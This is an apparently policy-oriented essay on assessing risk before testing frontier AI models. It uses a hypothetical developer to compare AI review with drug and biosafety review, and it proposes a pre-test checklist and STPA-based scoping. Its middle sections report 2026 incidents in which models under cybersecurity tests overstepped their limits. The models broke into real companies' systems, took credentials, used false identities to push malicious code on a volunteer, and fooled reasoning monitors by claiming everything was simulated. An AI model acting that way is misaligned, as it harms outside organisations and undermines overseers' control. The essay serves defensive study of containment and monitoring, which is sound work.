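The government finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that this was days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. A government review that starts shortly before partners receive a model would usually come too late to prevent this kind of accident during testing.

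Outsiders can't check how the procedure works in practice. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit, despite an agreement the two reached in September after a lawsuit.

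### New drugs

For decades, US drug regulation has required a review before a new drug is tested on people. The company must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its results from animal and laboratory tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. It then has to wait 30 days. If the FDA sees an unreasonable danger, it can order a "clinical hold", and the trial can't begin until the company has dealt with the problem. If the FDA raises no objection, the trial can go ahead, provided a separate ethics committee has approved it.

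In the first phase of a drug trial, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to check for side effects and find a safe dose. To set the starting dose, they commonly take the highest dose that caused no harm in animals, convert it into a human equivalent, and divide by at least ten. If the converted figure were 50 milligrams, the first volunteers would get no more than 5. Later phases involve hundreds and then often thousands of people. Before the company can sell the drug, the FDA reviews all the results, which usually takes most of a year.

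A drug regulator has 30 days to review a proposed trial before the first human test and can block it. The executive order also provides for a 30-day review, but it comes after most of the developer's tests and gives the government no veto.

An AI developer could borrow several features of this system. It could write down its reasons before the test, begin with a low "dose" of tools and network access, and increase the dose only after checking the results. The analogy is weaker in other respects:

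- The volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and researchers know exactly who they are. If Auger broke out of Pellworth's test machines, it could harm companies that had never heard of the test.
- A drug is the same molecule on the day of sale as it was in the trial. Pellworth could retrain Auger or give it new tools every month, and the old results might no longer apply.
- The FDA mostly weighs benefits and harms to the same patients. With a dual-use model, the customers get most of the benefit while a criminal's victims bear much of the harm.
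- Animal tests give researchers some idea of a safe human dose. Nobody has an equally well-tested way to convert the behaviour of a small model into a safe level of access for a larger one.

### Hazardous biological research

The review of hazardous biology research is a closer match, because there too the experiment itself can harm people outside the laboratory. In 1974, leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to discuss how to resume safely, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first guidelines for such research in 1976.

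Under those guidelines, an institution that receives NIH money for such research must have a biosafety committee with at least five members, at least two of whom have no other connection with the institution. Researchers tell the committee which organism they will use, what they plan to do to it and how the laboratory will contain it. The committee considers the organism's risk group, on a scale from 1 to 4, and decides which level of containment the work needs. For many experiments, researchers must wait for the committee's approval. Some lower-risk work can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and a few of the riskiest experiments also need NIH's approval.

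Under this system, the committee reviews one experiment in one laboratory and doesn't have to forecast a product's whole future, which makes it a practical model for the assessment before testing. Pellworth could ask its testers for a few pages on what they expect Auger can do, which systems it could reach and how they would stop it. Three colleagues and two outsiders could read this in an afternoon. They could let a written quiz go ahead once the testers have notified them, but require approval before any test in which Auger attacks a live system.

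Even so, the comparison has limits. Biologists can assign a familiar virus to a risk group because doctors have seen what it does to people, whereas a new model has no such history. A model might also search for a way out of containment while trying to complete a task, which a virus doesn't do. The government's power over the laboratories comes largely from its funding, so it has much less power over an AI company that pays for its own research. Finally, the committees have focused mainly on accidents. They were not set up to judge whether someone will misuse the results, so the US government added separate policies for dual-use research. Those policies have proved harder to settle. In May 2025, President Trump paused federal funding for some dangerous experiments and ordered officials to write a new policy.

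### Should review be voluntary or mandatory?

The main argument for voluntary review is that AI changes quickly. If a law had required a particular biology test in 2024, developers might still be running it long after their models could easily pass it, and officials might take a pass as proof of safety. A voluntary scheme is easier to revise. Companies may also be more willing to share awkward findings with officials who can't use them to block a product, and the government doesn't need enough experts to license every model. Small developers avoid the cost of a procedure designed for large ones. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies that take part may work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security, though they may also face more probing questions about their models.

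But a voluntary scheme doesn't cover companies that decline to join. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers could decline, and that narrow criteria or a short review could also let risks through. Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose Pellworth would lose $1 million in sales during a 30-day review that its main rival skips. Pellworth would bear that loss, while much of the benefit would go to strangers whose systems stay safe. Under a mandatory rule, both companies would have to wait.

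Companies' past conduct gives this argument some support. When the EU's Code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign it, though OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. CSET cited reviews from that period which found that almost no developer had defined an acceptable level of risk. In one of those reviews, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Developers have published much more since then, partly because laws now require it.

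The system is also not entirely voluntary in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company may therefore face government pressure with no published rule explaining what to expect, so clear mandatory criteria could protect developers as well as the public. The secrecy of the present framework is a separate fault, because the White House could publish a voluntary framework or keep a mandatory one secret.

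Some US politicians and officials have considered going further. Bullock, writing in Lawfare, reports that senior officials considered a mandatory FDA-style scheme after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In July, members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A testing requirement would not by itself close the gap before testing, and might widen it if companies rushed into dangerous tests to meet a deadline.

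A government could require developers to write an assessment, use a particular method, or get permission. The case for requiring a written assessment is the strongest, because an assessment costs little compared with training a model, and the people it protects have no say in whether the test goes ahead. A law could require developers to date and file an assessment before the first test in which a model can act on outside systems, but let them choose the method, much as California already does for its public reports. Required methods could become outdated, as supporters of voluntary review fear.

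Permission is the hardest of the three. A developer may run hundreds of tests on a single model, and a government that had to approve each one would either cause long delays or approve most of them without review. The biosafety committees suggest a workable compromise, in which low-risk tests need only a notice and the few that could do serious harm outside the building need a reviewer's approval.

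## The assessment before testing

A model test can harm people outside the laboratory, because testers let an unfamiliar model act and often remove the protections that customers' copies will have. To measure how well Auger can attack a network, Pellworth has to switch off Auger's refusals first, since a refusal doesn't show whether Auger could do the task. It also has to repeat the task many times, because one failure could be bad luck. Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the work before a release typically involves at least thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours. No team could read the full record of so many runs in that time.

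Cybersecurity tests carry an extra danger because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, they favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles. To score well, a model must keep looking for other approaches when its first one fails, and it may find some outside the exercise.

### The incidents of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs (each a single attempt by a model at one task) in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which it groups into three incidents, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag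 exercises, which require them to find a piece of secret information on another machine. In the most serious incident, models in four runs obtained credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It was in a set of transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

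The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, some aimed at real people. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

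The public knows less about Meta's incident. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a company's systems and made changes during tests Meta ran with Irregular. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta confirmed an incident and promised a full account once it had the facts.

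Google's case came out later still. Willison's running list of such incidents, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), records that Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May and stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Google knew by July but confirmed it only in September, after a newspaper asked. Because disclosure can come this late, any count of these incidents is a minimum.

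Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had incidents in environments that Irregular supplied, so their reports are not independent evidence that models everywhere are breaking out. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario and Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its incidents, but on either account one supplier's set-up affected all four developers.

### Which assumptions failed, and who noticed

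Anthropic stated in its prompts that the model had no internet access, but the company and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the access was open. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Irregular had also invented a company as the target and assumed that no real one had the same name. It had checked the name but missed a little-known website that used it.

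AISI knowingly left internet access open so that agents could download tools, but did not anticipate that they would use the connection against people. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. However, OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, points out that the prompt gave no explicit rules for using the open internet.

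Testers also cannot assume that a capable model will recognise a real system and leave it alone. Anthropic showed separate copies of its Mythos 5 model the evidence from one incident, piece by piece. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from only about 1% of them. In July Anthropic had explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards seeing the systems as part of the exercise, and that the models had also been reckless.

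One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. But when researchers replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Most of the victims did not notice the intrusions. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dated from April, and the company identified all three on 24 July, the day after it began looking. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. AISI's general security monitoring was much quicker, detecting unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

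Neither organisation had monitoring that could reliably catch such behaviour as it happened. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the developers took to notice. Her criticism seems fair, because the developers had chosen tests in which the task was to attack computers.

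### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If runs were independent, like separate tosses of a coin, the chance that 10,000 more would pass without an incident would be:

(1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.65

That leaves about a 35% chance of at least one run like the six. The calculation usefully shows that an event too rare for a tester to find by hand can still be fairly likely over a whole programme of tests, but it is misleading as a forecast.

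Four of the six runs shared one scenario, whose invented target had a real namesake, so they were hardly independent. Counting them as one gives 3 in 141,006, and the chance over 10,000 runs falls to about 19%. This estimate still spreads the risk evenly across all the runs, although a few faulty scenarios accounted for most of it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had run the namesake scenario 1,000 times. Its rate would then be 4 in 1,000, and 100 more runs of it would carry a 33% chance of another incident. Ten thousand runs of properly isolated scenarios would carry almost no risk from this cause.

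Including irrelevant transcripts in the denominator can also make the rate look arbitrarily small. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacking computers.

AISI's runs show how much the incident rate depends on the set-up. Ten of its 122 runs had incidents, or about 1 in 12. That is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, and at that rate ten more runs would have a 57% chance of producing at least one more incident. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs of Mythos 5, or about one run in five. The incidents weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

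After the incidents, Anthropic added an exercise that has no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The company is unsure how far these results apply to the real world, since the models correctly said that the exercise was simulated. Still, the same Mythos 5 that produced one of Anthropic's original six runs took a severely harmful action in most attempts at this exercise.

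A better estimate combines the chance that the set-up is faulty with what would happen if it were. Suppose Pellworth plans 2,000 runs in which Auger attacks a mock network. Pellworth thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the test machines have an internet connection nobody has noticed. If they do, each run has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching an outsider. On average, then, 1 run in 2,000 would reach an outsider.

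| | If each run had its own separate 1 in 2,000 chance | If all runs share the same possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one incident | 63% | 5% |
| Average number of incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Average number, if there are any | 1.6 | 20 |

The first calculation makes trouble look much more likely and much milder than it is. The second also suggests where Pellworth should focus. Cutting the programme to 1,000 runs would barely change the 5%, because a faulty set-up would still almost certainly cause an incident, but halving the chance of a fault would halve the risk. Watching ten trial runs on a faulty set-up would reveal the problem only about 10% of the time, while an engineer who tried to open an outside website from a test machine would find the open connection in a minute.

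### A checklist before the first run

Pellworth could turn these lessons into eight steps and finish them in order before Auger's first run. Several come from the practices that Anthropic set out in August for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and that it also follows internally. These practices are one company's choices, and no law requires them. AISI accepts in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

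1. State the purpose of the test. The testers write down which decision the result will inform and what result would change it. If no result would, the test isn't worth its risk. The purpose also determines which safeguards have to come off. Pellworth doesn't need to disable Auger's refusals to find out how well it repairs code. Anthropic's practices do not include this step.

2. Verify the isolation. Anthropic's default is a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. Testers should check this before every evaluation. AISI has moved in the same direction, and now expects its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with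 instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. That is Anthropic's own choice, and a debatable one for a small company, because it means asking an untried model to practise escaping.

3. State the limits as instructions. Every prompt should name the permitted targets, the permitted actions and the edge of the network. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence becomes false if somebody has misconfigured the machine, and the model then has a reason to treat real systems as fake. This wording, too, is Anthropic's choice. Instructions are a weak barrier by themselves. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the limits, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The runs in the real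 incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

4. Check that the model can solve the task within those limits. Both Anthropic and AISI now do this. In a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. A solvable task is not a guarantee, because some of AISI's agents went beyond their limits even when they had all the instructions they needed.

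5. List the outsiders who could be affected. Anthropic's August practices have no separate step for this, though the incidents suggest that they should. In one of the July cases, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that the model had never targeted. The list should therefore cover shared services and their users as well as the owners of similar names. Irregular now thinks testers should recheck invented names before each run, because people register new websites all the time. The list should also include contact details, since Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations days after it had begun notifying them.

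6. Monitor the test live. Anthropic asks for continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, its actions and its network traffic, by a monitor that knows the limits of the exercise. AISI has also adopted live monitoring. OpenAI's goal, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), is to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes. That could be too slow for Pellworth if 50 copies of Auger were running at once.

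7. Set the stop conditions. Under Anthropic's practices, the monitor ends a run that breaks the limits and alerts a human. The company's own tool goes further and blocks the action before it takes effect. Pellworth should stop all 50 copies when one of them strays, since the rest may share the same open connection. It should also stop if the monitor itself fails.

8. Name the person who approves the start. Anthropic's list leaves this out as well. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Meta about its incident, was concerned about how the company authorises weaker safeguards during tests. One named person should read the other seven answers and sign, and it shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date. If an outside company runs the test, it should sign the same document, so that the two can't hold different beliefs about the network. The approval should lapse when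 the model, the tools or the supplier changes. That rule would have forced AISI to reconsider its old judgement about internet access.

The sixth step is difficult because, as Irregular explains, most monitoring tools flag nearly everything in a cyber test, where the model is supposed to be attacking something. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, but that a different set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. A simple rule that blocks any connection to an address not on the list doesn't depend on what the model claims, so Pellworth should have one whatever else it uses.

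A half-page assessment would be enough for a test in which Auger only reads a program and lists its flaws. The full procedure is for tests in which the model can run commands or send messages. Models can also do these things during training, so training needs the same care. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

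### Realism against containment

Security firms have isolated their test machines for a generation, but some specialists now think that AI models need a more open environment. In the Bloomberg report that Claims Journal republished, Lahav argues that a model's abilities must be measured in conditions as close as possible to the real threat. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model. Lahav has a commercial interest in this view because Irregular sells realistic tests, but the argument deserves an answer because if Pellworth underestimated Auger and released it too freely, many more people could suffer than in any testing accident.

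Containment may also make a model behave better than it would in use, because a sealed network with a list of rules looks like a test.

However, if Pellworth knows that its sealed test probably understates Auger's ability, it can add a larger margin of safety to the result, but it has no similar way to correct an intrusion into an outside hospital or bank. Testers should therefore prioritize containment when they first test a model. The case for opening the network becomes stronger only as they learn how the model behaves.

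Testers can recover some of the realism without full internet access. Pellworth could download the tools Auger is likely to need and put copies of them inside the sandbox, or allow connections to a short list of addresses. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had introduced tighter, finer-grained internet controls, added live monitoring, redesigned its tests and resumed most of the work. Anthropic still allows for exceptions when a test needs the internet, and says it will work with the evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

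The most dangerous combination is a model with its safeguards disabled and access to the internet. AISI ran tests with this combination and without live monitoring. Anthropic combined the two by accident. It writes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and it later found that the cyber safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it first reported.

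Pellworth could split the work into two tests. In the first, Auger would run in a sealed sandbox without its refusals, which would show what it can do with the tools it has. In the second, Auger would keep its refusals and have limited internet access under live monitoring, much as a customer would use it. Neither test would show what an attacker could do with both an unrestricted Auger and the open internet. That gap would matter a lot if Pellworth planned to publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could create that combination. The gap is smaller for a product that stays on Pellworth's own servers, and the company could allow for it with a wider margin of safety.

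## Setting the scope of the assessment

Before Pellworth can estimate how likely a harm is, it has to decide which harms to consider. The scope of an assessment is the set of hazards, people, systems and dates it covers. Any risk outside the scope is in practice treated as zero, because nobody will study it or add a safeguard against it.

Pellworth can't include everything, because the choices multiply. Suppose it lists 4 hazards, 5 kinds of actor, 3 forms of access, 4 sets of tools, 6 groups of people and 2 periods. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 2,880 combinations, which would take one person about three years at two hours each. Halving the numbers of hazards and tool sets would leave 720, or less than ten months' work. Pellworth should therefore list widely, study the most worrying combinations, and record why it dropped the others so that a reader can object.

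### Hazards and actors

If the assessment covers only a short list of hazards, staff can work on the ones they understand. Pellworth's engineers can judge software flaws well, but they know nothing about biological viruses. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in its AI 800-1 draft that information about some risks, such as biological weapons, may be closely guarded, and that a developer may have no access to the right experts. But Auger is a general-purpose model, and a customer can ask it about chemistry as easily as about code. Pellworth could run a cheap screening test in each unfamiliar field to find out whether it needs to hire an expert to judge the danger properly.

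The institute recommends writing "threat profiles" of actors who might misuse the model. Each profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model helps with, and the harm that would result. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use an ability to find flaws automatically in different ways. Each profile takes time to write, so a company has reason to write only a few.

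An assessment should define its few threat actors precisely, since nobody can estimate what "hackers" will do. A good example in the glossary of the European Commission's Code of Practice describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group has its own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target.

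The main argument for a wider list is that threat profiles include only people who mean harm. They leave out a customer's engineer who gives the agent too many permissions without meaning harm, and the agent itself, which might go beyond its instructions without anyone directing it to.

### Access, tools and connected software

The AI Safety Institute recommends considering every level of access, from a limited online interface to the model's code and weights, and finding the lowest level at which a red team (testers who play the attackers) can reach its goal. Assessing only the access the company plans to sell is simpler, but it ignores thieves and dishonest employees. If Pellworth's red team succeeds through the ordinary interface, the refusals and identity checks need work. If the team can succeed only with the weights, theft is the main concern, and the security of Pellworth's servers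 matters more.

Tools are harder to limit because customers can connect a general-purpose model to almost any program, and Pellworth can't foresee them all. But a model that can only write text is much less dangerous than the same model with control of a pump. IAPS asked the institute to consider a model's "affordances", roughly what its tools and surroundings allow it to do.

The EU Code formally applies to models, not to the finished systems that companies build with them, but its signatories accept that an assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. For tests, the Code sets a workable limit. A company should test its model with the connections it plans or is considering, and with those it knows people use with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use. If customers of Pellworth's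 previous model linked it to their billing systems, billing systems belong in the scope for Auger.

### People affected and the period

Customers are the easiest people to include because Pellworth knows their names and has contracts with them. The people who drink a customer's water have no contract with Pellworth and may never have heard of it, but they could suffer more. (Working out which homes depend on which pump is part of mapping critical infrastructure.)

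In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that official guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but that helps only people who notice an incident. Pellworth should therefore add everyone the release could affect to the list of outsiders it drew up before testing. The EU Code lists interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways to learn how a model affects ordinary people.

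If the assessment covers a short period, its forecasts are easier to check and less likely to be wrong. The EU Code requires companies to review their general framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and to consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. A year is a sensible default for a product that the company can switch off, but it is too short for published weights because people can keep using them indefinitely.

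A single end date can also exclude harms that develop slowly. If Auger installs a bad repair in month 11 and the pump fails in month 14, an assessment that stops at month 12 includes the sale but misses the failure. Pellworth can avoid this by setting two periods, such as one year of sales and two years for any resulting harm to appear.

### Two published scopes

The AI 800-1 draft has seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, add safeguards, monitor use, and disclose what the company has done. Its scope is deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. The EU Code lists "specified systemic risks" that all signatories must assess, and requires them to search for others.

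| | AI 800-1, second draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harms it names | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation |
| Search for others | Developers add new threat profiles as research reveals new kinds of misuse | A structured search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
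| Test for inclusion | The model must add to what people can already do | The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale |
| Main audience | The model's first developer, with shorter advice for eight other groups | The company that provides the model |
| What it leaves out | Accidents, discrimination, and harms that nobody intends | Harms that weaker models cause just as easily, and harms that stay small or local |

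The European search for risks is much wider than its list of four. Companies also have to consider risks such as major accidents, damage to infrastructure, harm to mental health, loss of privacy and the concentration of power, as well as possible sources of risk, including a model's conflicts with other AI systems. A serious hazard can easily be missing from the list of four. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how US government auditors got four popular chatbots to help plan attacks with conventional weapons. None of the four specified risks clearly covers such attacks.

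The EU Code's test for inclusion removes many of the risks that the search finds. Suppose Auger and a rival company's agent both work on one hospital's network, and each keeps reversing the other's repairs until a server stops. No single actor intends this harm, so it falls outside the US draft. A company following the EU Code might well find the risk, but could then exclude it because one hospital's server has little effect on the European market. Someone would still need to consider the risk to the hospital's patients.

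US guidance has another gap, between AI 800-1, which covers misuse, and the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which cover uninstructed actions by agents. If a water company tells Auger to install repairs and Auger installs a bad one, nobody has misused the model, and Auger was acting on instructions. Neither document therefore covers the most ordinary accident with Pellworth's agent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that considers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together, but that report is about managing incidents, not assessing risks beforehand.

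### What commenters asked for

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft of AI 800-1, according to NIST, and the second draft reflects some of their requests. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, objected that the first draft concentrated on developers and neglected deployers and the companies between them. They also thought it treated models too uniformly, since risk depends partly on who can access the weights. They suggested using marginal risk to distinguish widely open models from tightly controlled ones. The second draft has more advice for companies other than developers and puts more emphasis on marginal risk.

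SIIA also wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" if technical guidance for it doesn't yet exist. This is fair, because a developer can't follow advice that nobody knows how to carry out. But the label could give companies an excuse to drop the hazards that are hardest to measure, which are not necessarily the least dangerous.

Others wanted the draft to cover more. The Center for Data Innovation had asked for attention to networks of agents, which NIST's summary of the main changes doesn't mention. The center also wanted NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. In comments to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested extending parts of the guidance to biological design tools, specialised models that may be dangerous without being general-purpose.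 They also asked for a clearer definition of a dual-use foundation model. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the definition's technical criteria on training and size, though they thought few if any posed serious risks at the time.

In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology accepted the draft's limits, since no single document can practically cover every risk. It noted that the draft omits discrimination and accidental harm, among other risks, and stressed that developers should keep working on both. Its main request about the assessment itself was to include independent experts, who have less stake in the result than employees do, and social scientists, who are better placed than engineers to find out how the likely attackers behave. Pellworth might gain more from one independent expert than from a longer list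 of hazards, because an outsider has less reason to avoid awkward questions.

### Finding hazards with STPA

A company still needs a way to find hazards that aren't on anyone's list. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading AI companies' published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method. Mylius suggests using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence.

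Older methods usually look for a part that might break, while STPA also looks for accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company in Washington state that installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the ferries triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

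STPA has four steps.

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as deaths or a town without water, and which states of the system could lead to them. STPA calls these states "hazards", a narrower meaning than a source of possible harm. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, includes drawing the boundary between the system and its environment in this step.

2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of every controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, with the commands it gives and the information it gets back.

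3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time.

4. Work out why each unsafe command might happen. Often the controller has a false belief about what it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

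Pellworth could apply this to a water company that uses the agent. The loss to prevent is a town without water, and the dangerous state is that both of its pumps are off at once. The controllers include Pellworth's update team, the Auger agent, and the water company's engineer. Two of their commands are enough to show the third step:

| How the command is unsafe | Auger installs a repair on a pump's controller | The engineer switches Auger off |
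|---|---|---|
| Not given | An attacker uses the unrepaired flaw to stop both pumps | Auger goes on to install the same bad repair on the second pump |
| Given, and does harm | The repair stops the pump | Auger stops halfway through a repair and leaves the pump unusable |
| Wrong time or order | Auger restarts the pump while the other is out for maintenance | The engineer acts after both pumps have failed |
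| Wrong duration | Auger keeps the pump off for hours of tests, and the other one overheats | Auger stays off for months, and new flaws go unrepaired |

In the case where Auger restarts one pump while the other is out for maintenance, Pellworth might discover in the fourth step that Auger relies on a maintenance record that the water company updates every night. On Tuesday morning the engineer takes the second pump out of service, as planned. Auger reads Monday night's record, concludes that the second pump is running, and restarts the first. The town is left without water, even though the repair is good, the record was accurate when the company wrote it, and the engineer followed the schedule.

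Testing how many flaws Auger can find would not reveal this problem. The remedy is a rule that Auger must not restart a pump unless a live reading shows that the other pump is running. The exercise also adds maintenance records to the list of connected software, which changes the scope of the assessment.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison made, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind the method, so their account may be somewhat too favorable. Mylius cites a more specific result from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

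The method produces a long list of possible failures without showing which are likely, and it can't find unsafe commands from a controller missing from the diagram. Mylius recommends using it alongside model evaluations and capability thresholds, not as a replacement. A company could save time by having a language model fill in the tables, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that such a tool needs its own safety analysis. Its examples of failures include a doctored system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved errors. Pellworth would be especially unwise to use Auger to analyse Auger's own hazards.

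### Two signs of bad scoping

If every hazard in the scope has a ready-made test, that is a warning sign. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, observe that researchers have produced many lists of AI risks and many benchmarks, but little guidance on which risks matter for a particular use. Benchmarks tend to ignore how a model will be used. A model that occasionally invents part of a summary gets the same score whether it will summarise film reviews, where the error may be harmless, or contracts, where it may be dangerous.

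Pellworth already has its test of 100 planted flaws, so it could easily write a scope that covers "finding flaws for attackers" and little else. That scope could leave out hazards the company has no test for, such as a repair that fixes a flaw but stops a pump. A reviewer can check for this problem by asking which hazards in the scope have no test. If every hazard has one, the company probably based the scope on the tests it already had.

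The other sign is a scope that covers only the company's own product. Suppose Pellworth's scope ended when Auger delivered a repair that passed its automatic checks. Pellworth would then leave the stale maintenance record to the water company, which might assume that Pellworth had checked when a restart was safe, and nobody would assess the repair and the stale record together.

Pellworth can't be expected to inspect the systems of 200 customers, but it can write down what it assumes about them, such as that maintenance records are never more than an hour old, and ask each customer to confirm it. If a customer updates its records only overnight, one email is enough to find the problem.

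### A scope statement for Auger

This statement covers Pellworth's decision to sell Auger through the online interface and as an agent. Internal use has a separate assessment.

| | In scope | Left out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Auger finds flaws in code that the customer doesn't own; the agent installs a faulty or badly timed repair; the agent exceeds its instructions; one bad update reaches every copy | Chemical and biological weapons, unless a screening test shows that Auger helps more than the best free model |
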